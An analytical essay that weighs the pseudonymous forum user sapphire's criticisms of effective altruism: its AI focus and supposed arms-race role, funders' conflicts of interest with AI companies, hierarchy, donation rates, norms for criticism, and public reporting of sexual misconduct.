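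Some of these people have since left EA's institutions, though not in the way sapphire had in mind. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and took its seat on OpenAI's board, joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*. Joe Carlsmith later joined Anthropic too, after about seven years as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

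### Was EA already about AI?

When 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AI, sapphire called the change less a pivot than "a codification of what has been long true". Sapphire accepts that money goes to other causes, but claims that the most influential and committed members have always cared most about AI and that staff at CEA strongly favour it. They also claim that many editions of the *EA Handbook*, CEA's introductory reader, devote much of their coverage of other causes to arguing for work on AI instead.

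Sarah Cheng of CEA disagreed. When she taught the introductory course with the previous version of the handbook, AI hardly came up until the week on longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. She saw no sign that the current version had changed this. The most recent evidence she knew of about CEA staff's priorities was a post on their own donations, in which animal welfare seemed to come up more often than AI safety.

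Cheng is convincing on the recent handbooks. Sapphire's description fits the 2018 edition better, and CEA has since listed that edition's tilt towards the long-term future among its mistakes. The donations are weaker evidence because, as Cheng said, only some staff took part. An employee who thinks AI matters most may still give to animal charities because large funders already pay for AI safety.

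A former clinician in the same discussion described a possible downside of the change. They had gone to 80,000 Hours, seen its long list of world problems, and ended up in a career preventing pandemics. They credited the charity with being open about where its work was already focused, but could not think of another introduction as good.

### Guilt over an arms race

In late 2024 sapphire made a more serious accusation, that the movement had started an arms race and made war more likely. "How could we have done something so terrible", they wrote after reading a "congressional report". This was almost certainly the annual report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published that November. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most work.

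The obvious link was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for FTX's Future Fund and then OpenAI. His essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. Sapphire noted that many important people had read it, but insisted that "the background work predates Leopold's involvement".

The user akash thought the essay had probably influenced the commission. But akash asked whether effective altruists had made Aschenbrenner write the essay's chapter on China, and whether any earlier EA work had argued for an arms race. Akash had the impression that most of the community opposed anything that might start a war between great powers. Michael Dickens called the report's recommendations very bad. He did not feel that he had contributed to them, though he wondered whether he could have done more to prevent them.

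Sapphire's comment gives no example of the background work. The most likely candidate is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy launched with $55 million in 2019 and that studies AI and China. But studying a rival's technology is very different from calling for a race, and other people in Washington wanted one. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who defended the recommendation to Reuters, advised the head of the defence software company Palantir. Effective altruists helped get officials to take powerful AI seriously, and at least one person from their institutions then argued for racing. They were contributors at most, so sapphire's phrase "starting an arms race" greatly overstates their role.

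### What to do when time is short

In an EA Forum comment, apparently from 2023, Sapphire wrote that they had spent years trying not to add to the problem, a kind of caution they had already given up. They argued that if AI is hard to align, meaning hard to give goals that are safe for people, then "we all die (or worse!)", so it was better to hope that alignment "isn't that hard" and try to steer events in a good direction.

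Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, objected that alignment is very likely hard and that people need plans for that case. Sapphire had written off "lost cause timelines", as if alignment were hard in some futures and easy in others. Leake replied that the difficulty is a fact of logic and the same in every future, so nobody can choose to live in one where alignment is easy.

Sapphire's approach makes sense if nothing anyone does would help if alignment is hard. If some work would help, the best choice depends partly on how likely alignment is to be hard. Suppose the chance is 80 per cent. Work that helps only if alignment is easy is then the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good, when it helps, as work that helps only if alignment is hard.

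Sapphire's later advice is more personal. Commenting on a LessWrong post by Nikola Jurkovic about preparing for human-level AI within about three years, Sapphire told people without special connections to avoid investments that are hard to sell, except perhaps housing, because land on Earth might stay valuable in many futures. Sapphire also advised them to prepare spiritually, in whatever way suits them, and to talk to the people they love. In response, Jurkovic added a section on adaptability and resilience to the post.

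Jeremiah England questioned the exception for housing. He argued that automation could make houses cheap to build, and that people might no longer need to live near the jobs and infrastructure that give residential land most of its value.

Another reader agreed with everything except what to do with money. They argued that even an entirely selfish person would do better to donate to groups that try to slow AI down, such as Pause AI, than to buy Nvidia shares. That is hard to believe. For someone who values their own life at $10 million, a $10,000 donation is only worth it if it cuts their risk of death by at least 0.1 percentage points, and a single donation of that size is unlikely to do that. Someone who cares about everybody could justify the donation more easily, because cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average.

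## Who should hold power in effective altruism, and how should they be criticised?

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, argues in *Criticism is sanctified in EA* (2024) that effective altruists treat criticism as good in itself and forget its downsides. She says that answering critics takes time and saps morale, and that much criticism is wrong or not worth the distraction. In her view, people who only criticise are safe in EA, while people who try to get things done are punished for it.

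Three days later sapphire replied, "Criticism of who?" They thought effective altruists had been "far too trusting of their actual leaders" and far too hard on people like Elmore. "Criticism of the locally powerful is undersupplied," sapphire wrote, while criticism of "random people" is "very oversupplied". Sapphire's example was the Future Fund, which had questioned them about far-fetched risks while FTX was committing fraud. The comment is the most upvoted in sapphire's stored listings.

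Other replies to Elmore partly support this. The user ethai noticed that critics with high status can easily shut down a small or new project, but not an established one. The user titotal defended criticism in general, because EA has no peer review or fact-checkers and relies on readers to catch mistakes. Ben Millwood thought the forum gives a false impression, because people criticise there and do most of their work elsewhere.

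Lorenzo Buonanno, a forum moderator writing in a personal capacity, said that hostile replies had helped to silence critics, including an anonymous group that reviewed AI safety organisations and the Happier Lives Institute, which had challenged GiveWell's estimates. He also listed Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's main funder, who had said that he wrote less on the forum because of attacks from effective altruists and would choose to be "less legible instead". This is a harder problem for sapphire, because if criticism makes Moskovitz more secretive, the movement will know less about the person it most needs to watch.

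### The funders' ties to AI companies

Sapphire's comment named two people with conflicts of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who did much to shape EA's approach to AI while running Open Philanthropy, is married to the sister of Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei. Moskovitz has financial ties to the AI industry.

Both statements are true, and both ties were public. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic three months after sapphire's comment.

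According to news reports in 2025, Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That would stop him from profiting personally, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

Sapphire says these conflicts "explain a lot" about EA's "strange approach to AI policy". They may explain some of it, but beliefs about AI could also have led to the conflicts, since people who thought AI was the most important issue in the world befriended, married and invested in others who agreed. Karnofsky also backed working with AI companies about four years before Anthropic existed, so a stake in Anthropic cannot have been his original motive. Personal loyalty could have been his motive, because the 2017 grant went to his housemate's employer. Outsiders could see this because it was disclosed, but they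 had no say over the grant.

Sapphire overstates Moskovitz's power in claiming that he and his wife have "control over almost all EA institutions". Moskovitz has written that he cannot control which norms the community chooses, but "I can control whether I fuel it". That choice still gives him a great deal of power, since few EA projects that cost more than $1 million a year can manage without his money.

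Sapphire also called Open Philanthropy "quite capricious". When a reader asked for an example, Davis Kingsley pointed to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, which had recently surprised people by withdrawing from several areas and had refused to name all of them publicly. Grantees who don't know which areas the funder has abandoned have good reason not to annoy it.

### A hierarchy or a circle of allies?

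In early 2023, sapphire complained more broadly that EA is "intensely hierarchical". They argued that people are rarely honest with someone they depend on, so "hierarchy destroys openness". Another user was puzzled, because EA seemed fairly flat and seemed to tolerate people who contradicted its leaders.

Sapphire answered that this was only the public image. They quoted Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Responding to *Doing EA Better*, the long critique published that January, Shlegeris had agreed that a "pretty tightly knit group of people who consider themselves allies" controls many EA organisations.

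One reader said the quotation had convinced them that EA was not a hierarchy. The reader agreed that a small group of friends influencing most of the funding is a problem, but said such a group has no middle management or corporate ladder.

The disagreement matters because the two accounts predict different things about who can dissent. In a hierarchy, junior people keep quiet and gain freedom as they rise. In a network of allies, freedom depends more on whether someone needs the network's money, jobs or invitations, so a student with other career plans can speak more freely than the director of a charity with one big funder. A boss can punish a critic only by demoting or dismissing them, which other people will notice, but a funder can turn down the critic's next application, and the critic may never learn why.

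The evidence fits the network better. Sapphire had cryptocurrency gains to live on and attacked the funders freely under a long-standing pseudonym. *Doing EA Better* promised further details only as far as possible without revealing who wrote it. *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, by someone who used a throwaway account in early 2021 after becoming unhappy with EA, links the practice to blacklists, an "inner circle" and funding.

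In 2022, effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their movement. One pseudonymous entrant, who feared for their career, warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The essay won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year. The loss is weak evidence, since most contest entries lose, but it fits sapphire's view that people tolerate criticism far more readily "when it isnt threatening". However, one academic critic has found effective altruists more open to criticism than other intellectual communities. That finding is still consistent with the network account, which implies that critics with university salaries will speak freely.

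A network can also have nobody responsible for what it does. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and wrote the software the EA Forum is based on, has stopped posting there and advises others to do the same. He writes in his profile that EA is probably doing great harm and that "there is no leadership or accountability in-place to fix it". Sapphire complains instead about too much hierarchy, but both describe powerful people who answer to no one below them.

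Sapphire also cited admission to EA Global, CEA's conference for committed members, as evidence of hierarchy. In early 2023 an applicant who had left a well-paid job and started a local EA group complained about being turned down. CEA says a rejection is not a judgement of the value of a person's work. Sapphire disagreed, quoting Eli Nathan, who led the conference. Nathan had said that very involved members might be less eager to attend an unselective event, and that open admission could keep people from having their most valuable conversations.

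Sapphire is right that CEA was judging people, though it judged how useful they would be to other guests, not how good they were. That difference is little comfort to someone hoping to find a job or a funder at the conference. But admissions cannot do much to keep dissenters out of the movement, because most applicants get in. CEA accepted about 76 per cent of them in 2022, when it turned down around 1,400 people, and 84 per cent in 2024. It now suspects that many people who would get in never apply, perhaps because they believe the bar is much higher than it is.

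### Are most members "the real deal"?

Sapphire also criticises ordinary members, despite their own plea to leave such people alone. Sapphire writes that most effective altruists "want to be rich and close to power" and are "not the real deal". Sapphire doesn't consider it altruistic to join an AI company early and make millions from its shares. They also say it doesn't take much altruism to worry about human extinction, since you and everyone you know would die.

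Sapphire's evidence is mostly about donations, above all the claim that people who have pledged a tenth of their income give that much on average only when they earn about $1 million a year. They restated the claim by asking for the income *X* at which pledgers earning at least *X* give an average of *X*/10. This version should put the threshold even lower than Jeff Kaufman's reading of just under $300,000, because most people in that group earn more than *X* and can meet the condition while giving less than a tenth. For example, if pledgers earning at least $200,000 had an average income of $300,000, they would meet it by giving an average of $20,000, or 6.7 per cent of their income.

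Sapphire also says that effective altruists earning $100,000 to $200,000 give around 5 per cent. That is well short of the pledge, but by sapphire's figure they are still about twice as generous as Americans as a whole, who give roughly 2 per cent of their disposable income. Giving What We Can has since passed 10,000 pledges, but that count doesn't show how many people keep their pledges.

Donation figures also leave out the pay some members give up. Someone who leaves a $150,000 job for a $70,000 one at a charity loses $80,000 a year before tax, but would look stingy in a survey if they then donated $2,000. People at AI companies don't have this excuse, since they can earn far more there than elsewhere. Sapphire's charge is fair for some of them, but a survey of donations cannot show that it applies to most effective altruists.

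### Starting again without the big funder

Sapphire wants people to leave the old institutions alone and "start something new". Reform is hard, sapphire says, but nobody can stop people from founding a charity. Sapphire would let new organisations take money from individual effective altruists, but not from anything connected to Open Philanthropy, CEA or Moskovitz. Founders could then build a better culture from the beginning.

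Sapphire also gives advice on what to found. They think some elite effective altruists took on projects that were too hard for them and would do a lot of damage if they went wrong. Sapphire now prefers to try "very crazy" things that can hurt only themselves and people who choose to copy them. They add that people who don't know how competent they are should make sure not to mess things up for others. This is a sensible rule for beginners, but it would exclude a lot of useful work, such as running a charity that treats patients, because treatment can do harm.

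The user huw replied that AIM was already doing something like this quite well in global health and animal welfare. AIM, formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, is an incubator that looks for promising charity ideas, recruits and trains people to found the charities, and helps them raise their initial funding. But huw thought AIM lacked the openness of the EA community, which anybody can join. AIM selects its founders from a large pool of applicants, much more strictly than EA Global selects its guests.

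AIM's graduates also show how hard sapphire's funding rule would be to keep. AIM incubated the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which persuades governments and manufacturers to take lead out of paint and later accepted money from Open Philanthropy. Refusing the money would have kept the charity independent but left more children exposed to lead.

GiveWell is an even more awkward case, since sapphire admires its founders partly for winning over Moskovitz. Under sapphire's rule, a new GiveWell would have to turn his money down. The rule makes sense for organisations that criticise AI companies or monitor other charities, because they need to be free to offend people, but it makes much less sense for one that distributes malaria nets.

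Lighthaven, the venue that sapphire supports because it is well run, comes closer to the model. Its owner, Habryka's Lightcone, has had to look for other donors since it lost Moskovitz's support. Lightcone can now criticise him and EA with little to lose, but it has less money as a result.

### Should critics give a warning?

Many effective altruists think critics should show an organisation a damaging post before publishing it, so that its reply can appear at the same time. In *Poll*, a 2025 EA Forum vote on whether critics should almost always give such notice, sapphire chose "100% disagree". Their only explanation was "Beware Trivial Inconveniences", a warning about small obstacles that they also apply to buying cryptocurrency.

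The proposal was fairly mild. It covered posts that could seriously damage a reputation if read without a response, and exempted replies to something the organisation had recently published. Critics would not have to change their text or correspond at length. Voters suggested giving an organisation of about seven people two or three weeks. One opponent thought the forum could solve the problem by displaying late replies more prominently, without burdening critics.

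Jeff Kaufman had argued in *Run Posts By Orgs* (2023) for giving organisations advance notice of posts about them. He said that organisations find it stressful to respond in a hurry, and respond badly when they do. He admitted that waiting is unpleasant and that the norm probably loses "a few good posts", since he has sometimes failed to finish a piece when he could not publish it at once. In its first day or so, the post received 171 points on the EA Forum and 19 on LessWrong.

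If the norm discourages one critical post in ten, the other nine need to become about 11 per cent more useful on average to make up for the loss. Better replies could easily achieve that if the lost posts were ordinary ones. But the people most likely to give up on posting are those who fear the organisation, and they may have the most important things to say. *Run Posts By Orgs* therefore exempts critics who expect retaliation or have had a bad experience with the organisation. The forum's moderators also do not ban people for posting without warning the organisation.

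Sapphire's total opposition is hard to reconcile with their reply to Elmore. Criticism published without warning hurts a small charity much more than it hurts Open Philanthropy, which has staff to answer it. If ordinary members get too much criticism and powerful ones too little, critics should warn small organisations but need not warn big ones.

### Reporting misconduct in public

Sapphire feels more strongly about sexual misconduct. In February 2023, *Time* magazine published an investigation of harassment and abuse in EA. In discussions of it, sapphire argued that private complaints seldom get anyone powerful removed, writing that "Private internal processes are not a vehicle for change." They advised survivors who want change to speak as publicly as they safely can, anonymously if necessary. They also argued that leaders who had mishandled such cases should lose their positions, because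 "no one has a right to be a leader".

The reasoning is that an organisation investigating its own leaders or their friends has an interest in finding little wrong. It can also keep the result private, so outsiders cannot tell a fair inquiry from a cover-up. Sapphire said that in the cases they knew, leaders had acted only after a public outcry. But cases that are handled well in private seldom become public, so the known cases will make private processes look worse than they are.

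A user who had worked on such cases for six years replied that private processes sometimes succeed, that they are usually easier on survivors, and that survivors should come first. Sapphire agreed that they are often better for the survivor, but still thought they rarely change who holds power. A survivor may want to be left in peace even though the community needs to know whom to keep away from its events. Sapphire's advice is for survivors who want change, and it would be wrong to press it on those who don't.

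Sarah Levin questioned whether anonymous statements work as well as sapphire believes. She said that insiders knew who had written the statements in one case sapphire relied on, and she doubted that truly anonymous accounts would have had nearly as much effect. If she is right, a survivor may have to let at least some people know who they are.

Publicity can also spread mistakes. Ivy Mazzola told sapphire that vague claims change as people repeat them, and urged them to be more careful about posting names. Even if each person retells a story correctly nine times in ten, it reaches the fourth person intact only 73 per cent of the time. Another user, Lauren Maria, favoured naming people because others might be deterred by the fear of losing their reputation. Naming can only deter people if the accusations are mostly accurate, since people who expect to be accused whatever they do have less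 reason to behave well.

On removing leaders, one reader pointed out that anyone who handles enough complaints will eventually get one wrong. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in each case has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one in fifty cases. The reader accepted that extreme mismanagement is different. A fair rule would take into account how bad the failure was and whether the leader tried to hide it.

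Jason, another forum user, proposed a way to keep cases private without leaving them to insiders. He suggested an independent body with long-term funding, run by neutral outsiders and loosely modelled on the board that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions. It could publish data on complaints and how organisations responded. This answers sapphire's main objection better than public accusation does, because the people judging a case would not owe their jobs to the accused or the accused's friends. But the body would need an endowment, because the most likely funder is Moskovitz, and if it needed a new grant every year it would depend on him as much as everyone else does.

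The EA Forum's moderators objected to how sapphire spoke out. In a thread about abuse, a moderator, Lizka, warned sapphire and one other user and put a person's name into cipher. Lizka explained that such discussions are vitally important but "can easily create more confusion and hurt than clarity", and that the moderators wanted to keep them productive. Two days later, the moderators banned sapphire for a month. Explaining the ban, Buonanno said that the team sets a higher bar for acting against criticism but that sapphire had broken the forum's norms several times.

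In what appears to be the same exchange, a user called wolframhead called sapphire's criticism "entirely legitimate" and said that EA might have done more harm than good by speeding up AI. The moderators work for a forum that depends heavily on Moskovitz's money, so readers could reasonably wonder whom the ban protected. But the ban lasted only a month, and sapphire's most popular comment in the listings, which attacks Moskovitz and Karnofsky by name, is still on the forum.
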